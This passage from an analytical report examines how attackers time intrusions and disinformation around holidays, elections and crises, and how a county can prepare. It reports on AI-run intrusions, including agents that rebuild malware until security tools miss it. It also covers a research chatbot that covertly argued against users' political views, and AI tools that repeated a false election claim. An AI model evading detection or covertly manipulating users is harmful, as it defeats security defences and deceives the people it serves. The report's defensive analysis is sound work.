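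On ordinary days, slower fixes can add more exposure than faster attacks. Suppose an organisation takes 30 days to install a fix and attackers take five days to exploit the flaw, leaving it exposed for 25 days. If attackers need only 12 hours, the exposure grows by 4.5 days, or 18%. If the organisation instead takes 13 days longer to install the fix, it grows by 52%. In the three-day storm, by contrast, the attackers' speed determines whether they can use the flaw at all.

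Opportunists also have more fresh flaws to choose from. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 146 newly announced serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. That is an average of nearly three a week, up from one or two. An attacker who sees an opportunity may therefore not need to have saved a flaw for it, provided the target uses one of the affected products.

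### The 22-second handoff

Two groups of criminals often carry out a ransomware attack together. One breaks in, for example with malicious advertisements, and the other locks the files and demands a ransom. According to Kutscher, the median time between the break-in and the handoff to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

This is probably due more to a change in how the groups do business than to AI. The first group increasingly installs the second group's preferred malware during the break-in. Mandiant also sees more of these groups working together directly instead of buying and selling access on underground markets. In such cases, the second group has in effect agreed to take the network before anyone has broken into it. The 22 seconds are then the time a program takes to make contact, and no one has to make a decision during them.

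A faster handoff doesn't necessarily mean a faster attack, because the second group can still wait for a night or weekend to launch the ransomware. At the Onslow water utility in 2018, nine days passed between the Emotet infection and the Ryuk ransomware. But the defender loses the period when only minor malware is present and nobody can yet do serious damage with it. Kutscher advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as signs that a second intrusion is about to follow. In 2025, 30% of the ransomware operations Mandiant investigated began with an earlier compromise, twice the share in 2024.

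The change could also make some kinds of timing less common. When criminals advertised access for sale, a buyer could look for a company in the middle of a merger or a town in a flood zone. A group that receives every network its partner breaks into has less choice of victim at that stage. It may still sort through those networks later and choose when to attack each one, but the handoff figure would not reflect this.

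### What AI-run intrusions change

The best evidence on AI and the speed of attacks comes from AI companies that investigate misuse of their own models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that used Claude, the company's AI model, and that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic*, the group targeted about 30 organisations and automated 80–90% of the work, though people directed the campaign.

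Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several of them moved quickly:

- Criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it, went from first access to bulk theft at one software company within hours. In another case they turned a single stolen login token into full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.
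- A Russian-speaking criminal used one method, with small changes, to attack roughly 30 AI companies in about four days.
- A Chinese-speaking group had AI agents search for flaws around the clock, even while the operators were away. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in a month.
- A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware. If they could, the agents rebuilt the malware until it passed.

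Anthropic also examined 13,873 observations of malicious activity. The most dangerous attackers stood out because AI ran their operations, not because they used more techniques.

Microsoft (2026), in a report covering July 2025 to June 2026, says that AI has compressed the security cycle "from days to minutes". Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, explains that this refers to the steps after a break-in, such as finding passwords, moving between machines and copying data out. Microsoft's researchers added that none of the methods were new. They also saw attackers starting to move towards attacks that need no human, and gave the example of JadePuffer, a campaign that researchers identified in July 2026.

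These accounts are good evidence that AI-run attacks can be fast, but weaker evidence of how much faster AI makes a typical attack. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and did not compare them with similar break-ins carried out without AI. Even before AI could help them, some criminals stole data within hours. Microsoft sells security products, so it benefits when customers believe they need faster defences. Anthropic also does not describe any of the attackers above as waiting for a holiday, a vote or a crisis.

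Moving faster inside a network could weaken attackers' main reason to attack at night, because they would probably succeed by day too. In the earlier example, where staff stop half of all attempts by day and a tenth at night, successful attacks are 1.8 times as common at night. If attackers finish in minutes, staff might stop only 20% of attempts by day and 4% at night, and the ratio would fall to 1.2.

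### More videos, but still more before elections

Storm-1516, the Russian network behind several fake videos during the 2024 US and 2025 German election campaigns, shows how AI can increase an attacker's output. Microsoft's threat analysts counted more than 1,000 AI videos made for the network in the first three months of 2026, or about 11 a day, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* (2026). Over 40% of the stories in the videos aimed to undermine support for Ukraine, and about a third concerned elections in other countries.

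Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, describes peaks in the network's output, even though a network producing on that scale might no longer need to choose its moments. In early 2026 it produced fake stories at twice the rate of a year before. They appeared almost daily in late March and early April, and several dozen items targeted Hungary around its parliamentary election. More than 25 concerned Armenia, which was due to vote in June.

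Higher volume alone does not make attacks cluster less. If a network makes 10 videos in an ordinary month and 30 in the month before an election, the rate ratio is 3. If AI lets it make ten times as many, it produces 100 and 300, and the ratio is still 3. The ratio would fall only if the network had been making fewer videos in ordinary months to save staff for the election, and AI removed the need to. But the number of extra videos before the vote rises from 20 to 200, and an election office would have to deal with all of them in the same few weeks.

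The number of videos is also a poor measure of how many stories reach the public. Bloomberg identified just over 190 fabricated stories from the network since August 2023, or about six a month. The network probably makes many videos for each story, or many that hardly anyone notices. NewsGuard (2026) counted the network's false claims about France and Germany and found 12 in 2024 and 34 between January 2025 and late February 2026. The monthly rate therefore rose from 1 to about 2.5, a much smaller change than video production might suggest. Those 34 claims drew 274 million views on X.

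A well-timed video can still find a large audience. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that it had more than 850,000 views within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The next morning, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools were repeating the claim. Independent researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, which made a similar accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president. The date looks deliberate, but with only one video, it could be chance. The video also came two weeks before election day, which gave the story time to spread. The model of rumours and rebuttals would predict that timing for a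 story that travels slowly.

Other operators publish constantly and change the subject when the news does. *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, describes channels that use AI for scripts, pictures and narration. The channels had published steadily since the summer of 2025. Their owners could profit from a war without predicting it because they were already producing videos when people started searching for news about it.

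Constant output can also fail to attract an audience. OpenAI (2025) described an operation that used several AI tools to make videos and posts. Its main account on X had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four reposts.

### Slow persuasion and late persuasion

Influence operators can try to change minds gradually over months or push hard near the decision. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment relevant to this choice. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who first used it for four weeks to get to know it. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version that quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening.

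The other participants used an ordinary chatbot for those eight weeks. At the end, some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. Velez and colleagues then measured support for a payment of $1,500 a month:

| Treatment | Change in the intended direction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 1 percentage point | −1.6 to 3.7 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 21 percentage points | 16.9 to 24.9 |

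The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants assigned to it never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. Lack of exposure was only part of the problem, because participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet their views moved no further. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

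This makes long preparation less useful to an attacker who wants to change minds. If the two effects lasted equally well, a late campaign that drew one person in 21 into an open conversation would move as many people as eight weeks of covert persuasion aimed at everybody. But getting that one person to talk would be hard. Velez and colleagues paid their participants, and in ordinary use few people discuss politics with a chatbot. Conversations about elections or voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026.

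The best time for an attacker to act depends on how long the effect lasts. In a side experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Three weeks later, about 60% of the immediate effect remained. If political persuasion fades at a similar rate, an attacker does better close to the vote but loses less than half of the effect by acting three weeks early. Recent exposure may also count for more. In the main experiment, the covert effect was almost three times as large among participants who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey. Velez and colleagues warn that this comparison does not show cause, because those participants may differ from the rest in other ways.

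The 21-point shift should not be applied to an election. The researchers measured it immediately after the conversation, and they chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it. They expect smaller effects on a polarised issue. The experiment also gave the persuader control over the chatbot, which a foreign network would not have. It did not measure success in winning followers, which is the purpose of patient work such as Iran's fake Scottish accounts. Long preparation may still give an attacker an audience for a late push, even if it changes few minds beforehand.

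### What happens to waiting when flaws expire sooner

The model of waiting shows roughly how much it would matter if flaws were shorter-lived. The example is again the die game with skewed stakes, with payoffs from 1 to 32, *w* = 0.9 and *S* = *P*/2.

At *P* = 0.8, the expected loss from using the means of attack, *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*, is 0.36 × 20.3 ≈ 7.3, so the attacker waits for a payoff of 8. At *P* = 0.3, the loss is 0.135 × 12.3 ≈ 1.7, so a payoff of 2 is enough.

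| Persistence | Average life of the means | Best threshold | Acts in | Rate ratio, years worth 8 or more against other years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 years | 8 | 3 years in 6 | No attacks in other years |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 4 | 4 years in 6 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 10 months | 2 | 5 years in 6 | 1.5 |

The average life is based on the assumption that flaws stop working at a steady rate. The last column applies to an attacker who still has a working means of attack. As persistence falls, attacks spread into ordinary years, but even at 0.3 they remain more common in the years with the highest stakes.

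All of this is an inference from a model with invented stakes, and nobody has shown that AI has cut persistence from 0.8 to 0.3, or by any other amount. A flaw also lasts until the target installs a fix, and Verizon's study found that targets were taking longer to do so. AI might shorten the life of a flaw at a large technology company while barely affecting the same flaw at a small utility.

AI can also lower the threshold by helping attackers replace a lost means of attack, since they then have less to lose by using it. If persistence stays at 0.8 but an attacker who has lost the means has an even chance each year of finding a new one, the best threshold falls from 8 to 4. AI agents that search for flaws day and night might offer better odds. Rebuilding detected malware, as the Russian group did, has a similar effect because it raises stealth. Raising *S* from 0.4 to 0.7 while *P* stays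 at 0.8 also lowers the threshold from 8 to 4.

Attackers can use a short-lived flaw immediately to plant a hidden way into a network, then wait, because their access can outlast the flaw. Kutscher reports that the median time to detect an intruder rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. For espionage cases the median was 122 days, and some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days in network equipment that security software does not monitor.

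If defenders find intruders at a steady rate and half remain undetected after 122 days, about 84% remain after one month, 60% after three months and 13% after a year. An intruder could reasonably wait for an election three months away, but not for a crisis that may be ten years away. These percentages are probably too low because they leave out intruders nobody has found. AI could therefore lead governments to hoard access instead of flaws.

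### Will attacks cluster more or less?

The best argument that AI will make attacks cluster more tightly around moments of institutional uncertainty is that people will still be slow to respond. A program can write a false evacuation notice in seconds, but a county still needs an official to approve the correction, and that official may be asleep or in a shelter. The delay helps attackers more as their attacks get faster.

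AI also makes it easy to choose a moment for every victim. A set of AI agents could follow the holidays, mergers and local weather of 500 organisations, which a small gang cannot do, and start each attack at the worst local hour for the victim. The largest change would come after earthquakes and other sudden events. Few attackers could previously use the first hours of such a window, because preparing took longer than the window lasted.

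The opposing argument is that AI gives attackers less reason to wait. It makes flaws easier to find, probably shortens the time they stay usable, and helps attackers recover after detection. An attacker with plenty of spare flaws can attack on an ordinary day and again on a holiday. AI agents can work around the clock on many victims at once, so attackers don't have to choose which to attack first. If intrusions take minutes, working at night also hides them less well than it used to.

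Both arguments could be right about different attackers. The case for flatter timing is stronger for criminals who steal data and demand money, because their stakes change little from day to day and they rarely waited long anyway. Influence operations are more likely to keep peaking around elections and wars, because public attention rises then no matter how little a video costs to make. A government planning sabotage still needs lasting access and still gains most during a conflict, so AI gives it little reason to strike earlier unless defenders become better at finding hidden intruders.

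Timing records cannot yet show whether AI is spreading attacks more evenly over time or concentrating them outside working hours. The rate ratio for ransomware outside working hours was 3.1 in Sophos' recent cases and 1.3 in FireEye's older ones. The higher recent ratio would fit concentration, but the two companies had different customers, and most of the Sophos cases predate the AI-run intrusions that Anthropic described in 2026. A better test would be for one company to calculate the ratio in the same way for 2025 and 2026. If criminals use AI mainly for speed and volume, the ratio should move towards 1. If they use it to choose when to attack, the ratio should rise, and attacks should peak at the same local hour in every time zone.

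### Changing the ratings

Until such results exist, a defender can adjust the rating of each weakness separately, according to what AI is likely to change:

| Means of attack | Likely effect of AI | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| A zero-day flaw in widely used software | More people search for it, so it expires sooner | Expect earlier use, on ordinary days too |
| A flaw for which a fix has just come out | Attackers may need hours instead of weeks | Treat a fix released during a window as urgent |
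| Hidden access to equipment that nobody monitors | Little, until defenders start looking there | Still expect an attacker to save it for a crisis |
| Stolen private documents | Attackers can sort a large theft quickly | Expect leaks of recently stolen documents as well as old ones |
| A false story or video | Preparation almost disappears | Expect one after any major event, scheduled or not |

The adjustment for stolen documents is based on the Russian espionage group's use of AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, which would once have taken a team of readers. In the Macron case, the newest stolen email was 11 days old when the files appeared. A thief who can search a campaign's mail in an afternoon could break in during the final week and still publish the most damaging messages before the vote, so a clean search of the network a month earlier would not protect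 the campaign.

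## Preparing systems, staff and authority before a window opens

A team can do most of the useful work before a window opens, while the people who know the systems are still available. For example, managers in a hypothetical county government with 900 employees and an IT team of six can repeat six steps every year: list the coming windows, measure how quickly the county detects and stops an attack in each, reduce exposure, assign authority, rehearse, and review.

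### Listing the windows

The IT manager, the emergency manager and the official who runs elections start by marking a calendar for the next 12 months with weekends, public holidays, election days, the property-tax deadline and the weekend when payroll moves to a new system. Some windows are internal, such as the two weeks when the one person who understands the network is away. The calendar can show hurricane season but not the day a hurricane will hit, so the county also needs a general plan for the first day of any sudden event.

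For each window, they record when it starts and ends, which services residents could not do without, and which weaknesses an attacker would most want to exploit then. The end date is easy to forget, but without one, staff may leave a temporary restriction in place until somebody finds a way around it.

### Measuring detection and response

Time-based security is a way of judging protection by the clock, which the American security writer Winn Schwartau popularised in the 1990s. A system is safe if

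protection time > detection time + response time

Protection time is how long an attacker needs to do lasting damage. Detection time is how long staff take to notice the attack, and response time is how long they then take to stop it. For example, a safe that resists drills for 30 minutes protects the money only if guards arrive sooner than that.

Suppose an attacker needs 12 hours to do lasting damage to the county. On a weekday, staff take three hours to notice an intrusion and one more to stop it, which leaves eight hours to spare. On a holiday night, nobody looks at the alerts from 6 p.m. until 8 a.m., so an intrusion that starts at 6 p.m. goes unnoticed for 14 hours. Stopping it takes another four hours, because the person who notices it spends three of them looking for somebody who can order a shutdown. The attacker therefore has 18 hours, six more than they need.

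The county could close that gap in several ways:

- **On-call cover.** Someone at home gets a phone call when a serious alert appears, which cuts detection to four hours.
- **Written authority.** The person who notices can order the shutdown, which cuts response to one hour.
- **Stronger barriers.** Separating the networks and adding a second login step means the attacker needs 20 hours instead of 12.
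- **Automatic isolation.** Software disconnects a machine that shows signs of an attack. It takes half an hour, but suppose it recognises only 70% of attacks.

The table shows the hours to spare on a holiday night against the original attacker and against one who works twice as fast. A negative number means the attacker finishes first.

| Measure | Detection plus response | Spare hours, original attacker | Spare hours, attacker twice as fast |
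|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | −6 | −12 |
| Written authority | 15 | −3 | −9 |
| Stronger barriers | 18 | 2 | −8 |
| On-call cover | 8 | 4 | −2 |
| On-call cover and written authority | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Automatic isolation, when it works | 0.5 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| Automatic isolation, when it misses | 18 | −6 | −12 |

Among the measures that work against every attack, on-call cover helps the most. Written authority costs almost nothing and has no effect alone, but it makes on-call cover fast enough against the quicker attacker. Stronger barriers help every day without calling anyone out at night, but AI may let attackers work twice as fast, which would halve the barriers' value. If attackers needed only three hours, even the weekday team would be too slow, and only automatic isolation would still help.

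Automatic isolation can also cause the outages it is meant to prevent. Software could wrongly disconnect the emergency dispatch system, or a false alarm on election night could take the results page offline during a close count. An intruder might trigger a false alarm on purpose. The county should therefore list the systems that only a person may disconnect.

Response times have to be measured with tests. The IT manager can send a harmless test alert on a holiday night and record when someone opens it and when they disconnect a test laptop. The slow results matter more than the average. If the whole response averages eight hours but one test in five takes 14, an attacker who needs 12 hours would succeed about one time in five.

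Protection time is harder to measure, though the county can hire testers to attempt a break-in and time them. It also shrinks if the intruder is already inside. An attacker who did ten of the 12 hours' work unnoticed the week before needs only two more, so even the weekday team is too slow. Finding and removing intruders before the window restores the full 12 hours.

### Covering nights and weekends

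In the Semperis survey, 78% of organisations cut their security staff by at least half on holidays and weekends. Halving may be less reckless than it sounds, because in the two counts of alerts described earlier, alerts came less than half as often at weekends as on weekdays, so half the staff would have slightly fewer alerts each than usual. The 6% of organisations with nobody on duty are more worrying. Small teams are also vulnerable, because halving a team of two leaves one person, who can't be on duty around the clock.

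Investigators found that ransomware launches clustered at night but showed little clustering at weekends, so a county that can pay for only one extra shift should probably use it on weeknights rather than Saturday afternoons.

On-call work can wear out a small team. Weekends and holidays make up about 115 days a year, or 38 days each if three people are qualified to cover them. Five neighbouring counties that pooled three people each would need fewer than eight days from each person. But each person would then hold logins to all five counties' systems, which would give attackers more logins to steal.

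### Reducing exposure

**Fixes and unused access.** In the week before a window, staff should install outstanding software fixes, delete accounts that former employees and suppliers no longer need, and switch off remote logins that nobody will use. If a supplier's login is off for four days, attackers cannot use it in that time, even if the county knows little about the supplier's security.

Many organisations freeze changes to their systems before a busy period, because changes can cause outages and the people who could repair them may be away. A freeze also makes intruders easier to spot, since any change during it is suspicious. However, it delays security fixes. At the rate Rapid7 counted for 2025, attackers start exploiting an average of about 5.6 newly announced serious flaws every two weeks. If the county uses 5% of the affected products, a two-week freeze has about a one-in-four chance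 of delaying at least one fix it needs. The freeze therefore needs a named person who can approve emergency fixes, and a way to test them quickly.

**Offline backups.** Ransomware does less lasting damage if the county has a recent copy of its files that can't be reached from its network, though backups don't help with stolen data. The county also needs older copies. The median intruder in Mandiant's 2025 cases went undetected for 14 days, so a county that keeps only two weeks of copies could find that they were all made after the break-in.

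To work manually when systems are down, staff need paper forms, printed phone numbers and practice in using them. There must also be enough trained people. If running a county's dispatch centre by hand takes 12 people a day and only 12 are trained, the county can manage one day but not a holiday weekend.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Institutions sometimes have to remove exposure with a few hours' notice. PHP is a programming language used on the servers behind about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers announced two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let someone run commands on a web server without logging in.

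According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first hint of one flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem from an outside audit. If a request hit the memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. Nobody then knew how to exploit this, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's extensions. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on one, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, a non-profit that funds much of PHP's development, called the delay "a structural failure".

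AI-assisted audits ended the debate. The security firm Calif began examining PHP on 30 July 2026 and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security firm Wiz reported further routes of attack on 24 August. The developers prepared fixes in secret and gave them early to large distributors, aiming to publish on Thursday 22 October. The plan held for 70 days and then failed quickly:

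- **17 October.** Researchers see the first attempts to exploit the flaws, as Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.
- **20 October, about 15:00 UTC.** The flaws' reference numbers start circulating online. By mistake, Calif publishes a video of its attack, and copies spread after Calif deletes it.
- **21 October, early.** Chainguard, a distributor that had received the fix in advance, releases software containing it. The foundation accuses Chainguard of letting attackers study the fix before most users could install it.
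- **21 October, 13:40 UTC.** PHP publishes the fixes a day early. The time comes from a European Union statement that EconoTimes cites in *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

For almost 23 hours, attackers knew that something was wrong and most institutions had no fix to install. Once a fix was available, installing it took more time, and many institutions closed their websites. McElroy (2026), in *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*, reports that the BBC and local councils were among them. Alion (2026), in *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取*, reports that the Wikimedia Foundation took some systems offline as a precaution, which left some users unable to read parts of Wikipedia. Wikimedia finished its emergency maintenance at 00:30 UTC on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000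 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026).

The closures also removed services that people needed. Yaktu's *Deux failles de PHP entraînent la mise hors ligne de nombreux sites* (2026), an AI-assisted digest of press reports, lists the French tax portal and the national weather service among the sites that closed. Taking a weather service offline during a storm could do more harm than an intruder would. French regional authorities moved their announcements to social media and noticeboards. Belgium's federal police closed some sites, but the emergency number 101 still worked.

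### What attacks followed

Attackers made a huge number of attempts, but few succeeded. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions by 22 October, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. On the weekend of 24 October, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successes on decoy servers he had deliberately made easy to break into. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that on 26 October there was still no public report of a confirmed victim. The security company Palo Alto Networks had just withdrawn its claim that a European government agency was a victim.

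Reports of real victims followed within days. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, describes two such reports on 29 October. The monitoring firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another company, Dream, reported that a suspected Chinese group had broken into 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October, after narrowing a list of about 19,000 firewalls to 240 targets. On 22 of the 24, the group only planted a hidden way back in, which is prepositioning. It went further on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation linked to the US government.

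By then a fix for PHP itself had been available for two or three days, but a firewall's owner usually has to wait for the manufacturer's own fix. On 26 October, Cisco and Oracle were still working out which of their products contained the flaws, according to *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026). Others could not install the fix because their software was too old. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes a scan of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, which found that at least 758,000 used versions that no longer receive fixes. Institutions can replace such software before a window, but rarely during one. In November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported that a further flaw had reopened the same route.

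### Was closing the sites worth it?

The lack of mass break-ins led to debate about whether the response was excessive. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, published on 3 December, asked whether the industry had overreacted to PHP2Shell and other flaws that AI had found. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thought that sharing fixes early had worked, but also that defenders "got lucky" because the flaws were hard to exploit.

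An institution should close a site if closing costs less than the expected loss it prevents, which is the cost of a break-in multiplied by the reduction in its probability. Suppose a day offline costs the county $20,000 and a break-in would cost $2 million. Closing for a day is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a break-in by more than one percentage point. On 21 October nobody could rule out a risk that high. A week later the risk to an ordinary website looked much smaller, so the same calculation could justify closing for a day but not for a week. The risk was 10% for the 240 firewalls on the Chinese group's list.

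The episode shows that many institutions could close at short notice and reopen within about a day, provided they had another way to reach the public. It does not show that closing prevented attacks. Most sites that stayed open also seem to have avoided attack, and nobody has published a comparison of unpatched sites that closed with similar ones that did not.

The emergency also came 13 days before the US midterm elections. An election office that froze its systems two weeks before the vote would have been one day into the freeze when PHP published the fixes.

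### Assigning authority in writing

PHP's security team is moving to majority decisions after deadlocking over the flaw, according to the foundation. A county has the same problem, and less time to resolve it, if three managers each think another should decide whether to shut down the billing system.

A one-page policy can prevent this. It might list systems that the county's IT person on duty can disconnect without asking, such as email, billing and public websites. For a second list, such as emergency dispatch and water plant controls, that person would have to call the emergency manager and then a deputy, and could act alone if neither answered within 15 minutes. The page should also name who decides to reconnect and state that the county will not punish an honest false alarm. Staff need a printed copy, because an attack may take down the system that stores it.

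### Rehearsing: the Jack Voltaic exercises

The best-known rehearsals for a combined crisis are the Jack Voltaic exercises, which the Army Cyber Institute, a US Army research centre, began in New York in August 2016. The first tested how a city's power, water, finance and emergency services would respond together to a cyberattack. The second, in Houston in July 2018, added a fictional Hurricane Miguel, which came ashore while hackers crashed systems at the Texas Medical Center and the port. Sobczak describes the Charleston workshop in May 2019, the first of six planned for that year, where about 60 officials discussed a scenario in which ransomware struck straight after a major hurricane. Two weeks earlier, a real ransomware attack had hit Baltimore's city government, costing it close to $20 million.

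The exercises exposed more organisational problems than technical ones. In Houston, for example, some participants did not know each other. Rich Johanning, who helped run the workshops, said cities did not always include cyberattacks in their emergency plans. They knew they needed power and water, but did not always know which single system mattered most.

These findings are observations by organisers and participants. They show that gaps existed, but not that anyone closed them or that participating cities later recovered faster. A county can get better evidence by running the same exercise twice, a year apart, and timing how long participants take to reach the right official and agree to a shutdown. The second run should use the holiday roster, because a rehearsal with the full weekday team doesn't measure how quickly holiday staff can respond.

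### Which measures have outcome data

No published study compares institutions that strengthened their defences for a window with similar ones that did not. The evidence for each measure is weaker than that, and varies:

| Measure | Best evidence | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Installing fixes promptly | Verizon's count of breaches that began with an exploited flaw | Outcome data, but for the whole year |
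| Manual fallback | Water kept running in Onslow | Outcome of one attack |
| Offline backups | Onslow's flooded backups | Outcome of one failure |
| Night and weekend cover | Ransomware launches cluster at night | Data on attackers, judgement about the cover |
| Closing services briefly | Few break-ins in October 2026, whether sites closed or not | Judgement |
| Written authority, exercises | Accounts by people who took part | Judgement |
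| Change freezes, automatic isolation | Reasoning about costs and speed | Judgement |

If a state can pay for night cover in only some of its counties each year, it could choose them by lottery. Comparing how long attacks go unnoticed in counties with and without cover would then give better data on whether the cover helps.

### Reviewing without wearing people out

After each window, the county should reopen what it closed, end the temporary rules and compare the measured times with the plan. It shouldn't judge the plan by whether an attack occurred. If the yearly risk of a serious attack is 2% and preparation halves it, the chance of a year without one rises only from 98% to 99%.

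The county should also count false alarms. Suppose the person on call gets two false alarms a night on 115 nights a year, and a real attack comes once in three years. That person gets 690 false alarms for every real attack, and someone who has safely slept through 600 of them will probably sleep through the next. The county should telephone people only for the few signals that nearly always mean trouble, and leave the rest until morning.

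General warnings also lose their effect with repetition. If an agency sends one before every public holiday, people learn that it contains nothing new. A warning is more useful if it sets a specific task and deadline, such as switching off suppliers' logins by Friday noon. Similarly, administrators who conclude from the argument about PHP2Shell that they overreacted in October may respond more slowly to the next flaw.

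A fixed calendar also helps an attacker who studies it. Suppose the county can afford full cover on only five of its 11 public holidays. If it covers the same five every year, an attacker can wait for one of the other six. If it draws the five at random each year, every holiday has a 45% chance of full cover, and the attacker cannot tell which ones lack it. Random selection works only if the roster stays secret, so the county should keep it out of the email system that an intruder would read first.

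## Keeping public information reliable while a window is open

Backups and on-call staff protect an institution's systems, but only a reliable public account can correct a false report that a polling place has moved. That account has to come early enough to matter, since silence leaves people to rely on rumours. It must also still be true the next day, because a false announcement gives people a reason to doubt the institution's next statement, which may be a correct election result.

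### Explaining procedures in advance

Prebunking means giving people accurate information before they meet false claims, sometimes with a warning that such claims are coming. Routine procedures are a good subject for it because outsiders easily misread them. In October 2024 a man in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, filmed a postal worker delivering a box of mail ballots to the courthouse and said it looked "very suspect". Michigan Public reports that the video had nearly six million views by 2 November. FactCheck.org's *Viral Video Doesn’t Show Fraud by Election Workers in PA* describes a similar mistake in Delaware County, where people shared a clip from the county's own live stream of the count and suggested it showed fraud. Staff in the clip were copying votes from damaged ballots so that a scanner could read them.

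An election office could explain both procedures weeks earlier. Researchers can also list likely rumours, because many return at every election. *Anticipating Election Misinformation in the 2026 Midterms* (Brouard and Harper, 2026), published 25 days before the vote, contains such a list.

Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, tested how well this works. Just before the 2022 US midterms, they divided about 3,800 Americans at random into three groups. One group read a warning about false claims, followed by material from CISA on how officials secure elections. Another read about Republican judges and officials who had rejected Donald Trump's claims of fraud. The third read a placebo text. The table shows how many then said that Joe Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner in 2020:

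| | Placebo | Prebunking | Republicans rejecting fraud claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71.8% | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| Republicans | 32.5% | 38.5% | 43.8% |

Prebunking also raised confidence in the coming 2022 count, but it did not measurably change how many seats people expected fraud to decide.

The effects were harder to detect later. In December, people who had read the prebunking text still thought fraud was less common in 2020 than the placebo group did, while the effect of the Republican testimony was mostly undetectable. But only 77% of participants answered that survey and 54% answered another in January, and none of the later estimates of the effects differed measurably from the first ones. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that prebunking lasts longer than testimony. In a parallel experiment that Carey and colleagues ran in Brazil after the 2022 presidential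 election, prebunking had the more consistent immediate effects.

A third experiment, with 2,030 Americans, tested whether the warning helped. Prebunking measurably raised confidence and lowered belief in fraud only when the researchers left the warning out. Brian Fogarty, one of the researchers, said that when people hear they might be misled, "they can become more skeptical of the message itself" (Lucy Institute's *‘Prebunking’ false election claims may boost trust in elections*). But the two versions did not differ measurably in their effect on beliefs about how common fraud is, and the warning did help people tell true statements about fraud from false ones. The safest reading is that most of the benefit comes from the facts about procedure.

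A much longer treatment had larger effects. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 871 conservative Republicans, recruited in the four days before the 2024 presidential election. The treatment group worked through about 24 modules on subjects such as the custody of ballots and voting by non-citizens, with an AI tutor and a reward for learning the facts. The control group had the same format and reward but studied the branches of government.

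On a scale from 0 to 100, the treatment raised confidence in US elections by 9.6 points more than the control, and by 14.7 points more among initially distrustful people. The difference remained two weeks later, but by then Trump had won, so these participants never had to accept a defeat, which is when trust matters most. Also, few voters would study 24 modules without a reward.

Shorter messages have smaller effects. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) found that confidence in the national election's administration fell less among people who read prebunking texts written with AI help. It fell by 0.17 on a ten-point scale with prebunking and by 0.37 without it, an estimated effect of 0.19. Stagnaro and colleagues also describe earlier failures, including a study of the 2022 race for governor of Arizona in which researchers successfully debunked particular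 claims but did not change people's wider beliefs about fraud.

An office should expect small gains from a leaflet or web page. If one voter in ten reads it, and it changes the minds of 3.6 in 100 of those readers, about 0.4% of the electorate will change their minds. Printing the same facts on the envelope of every mail ballot would reach far more people.

### Who speaks, and how sure they must be

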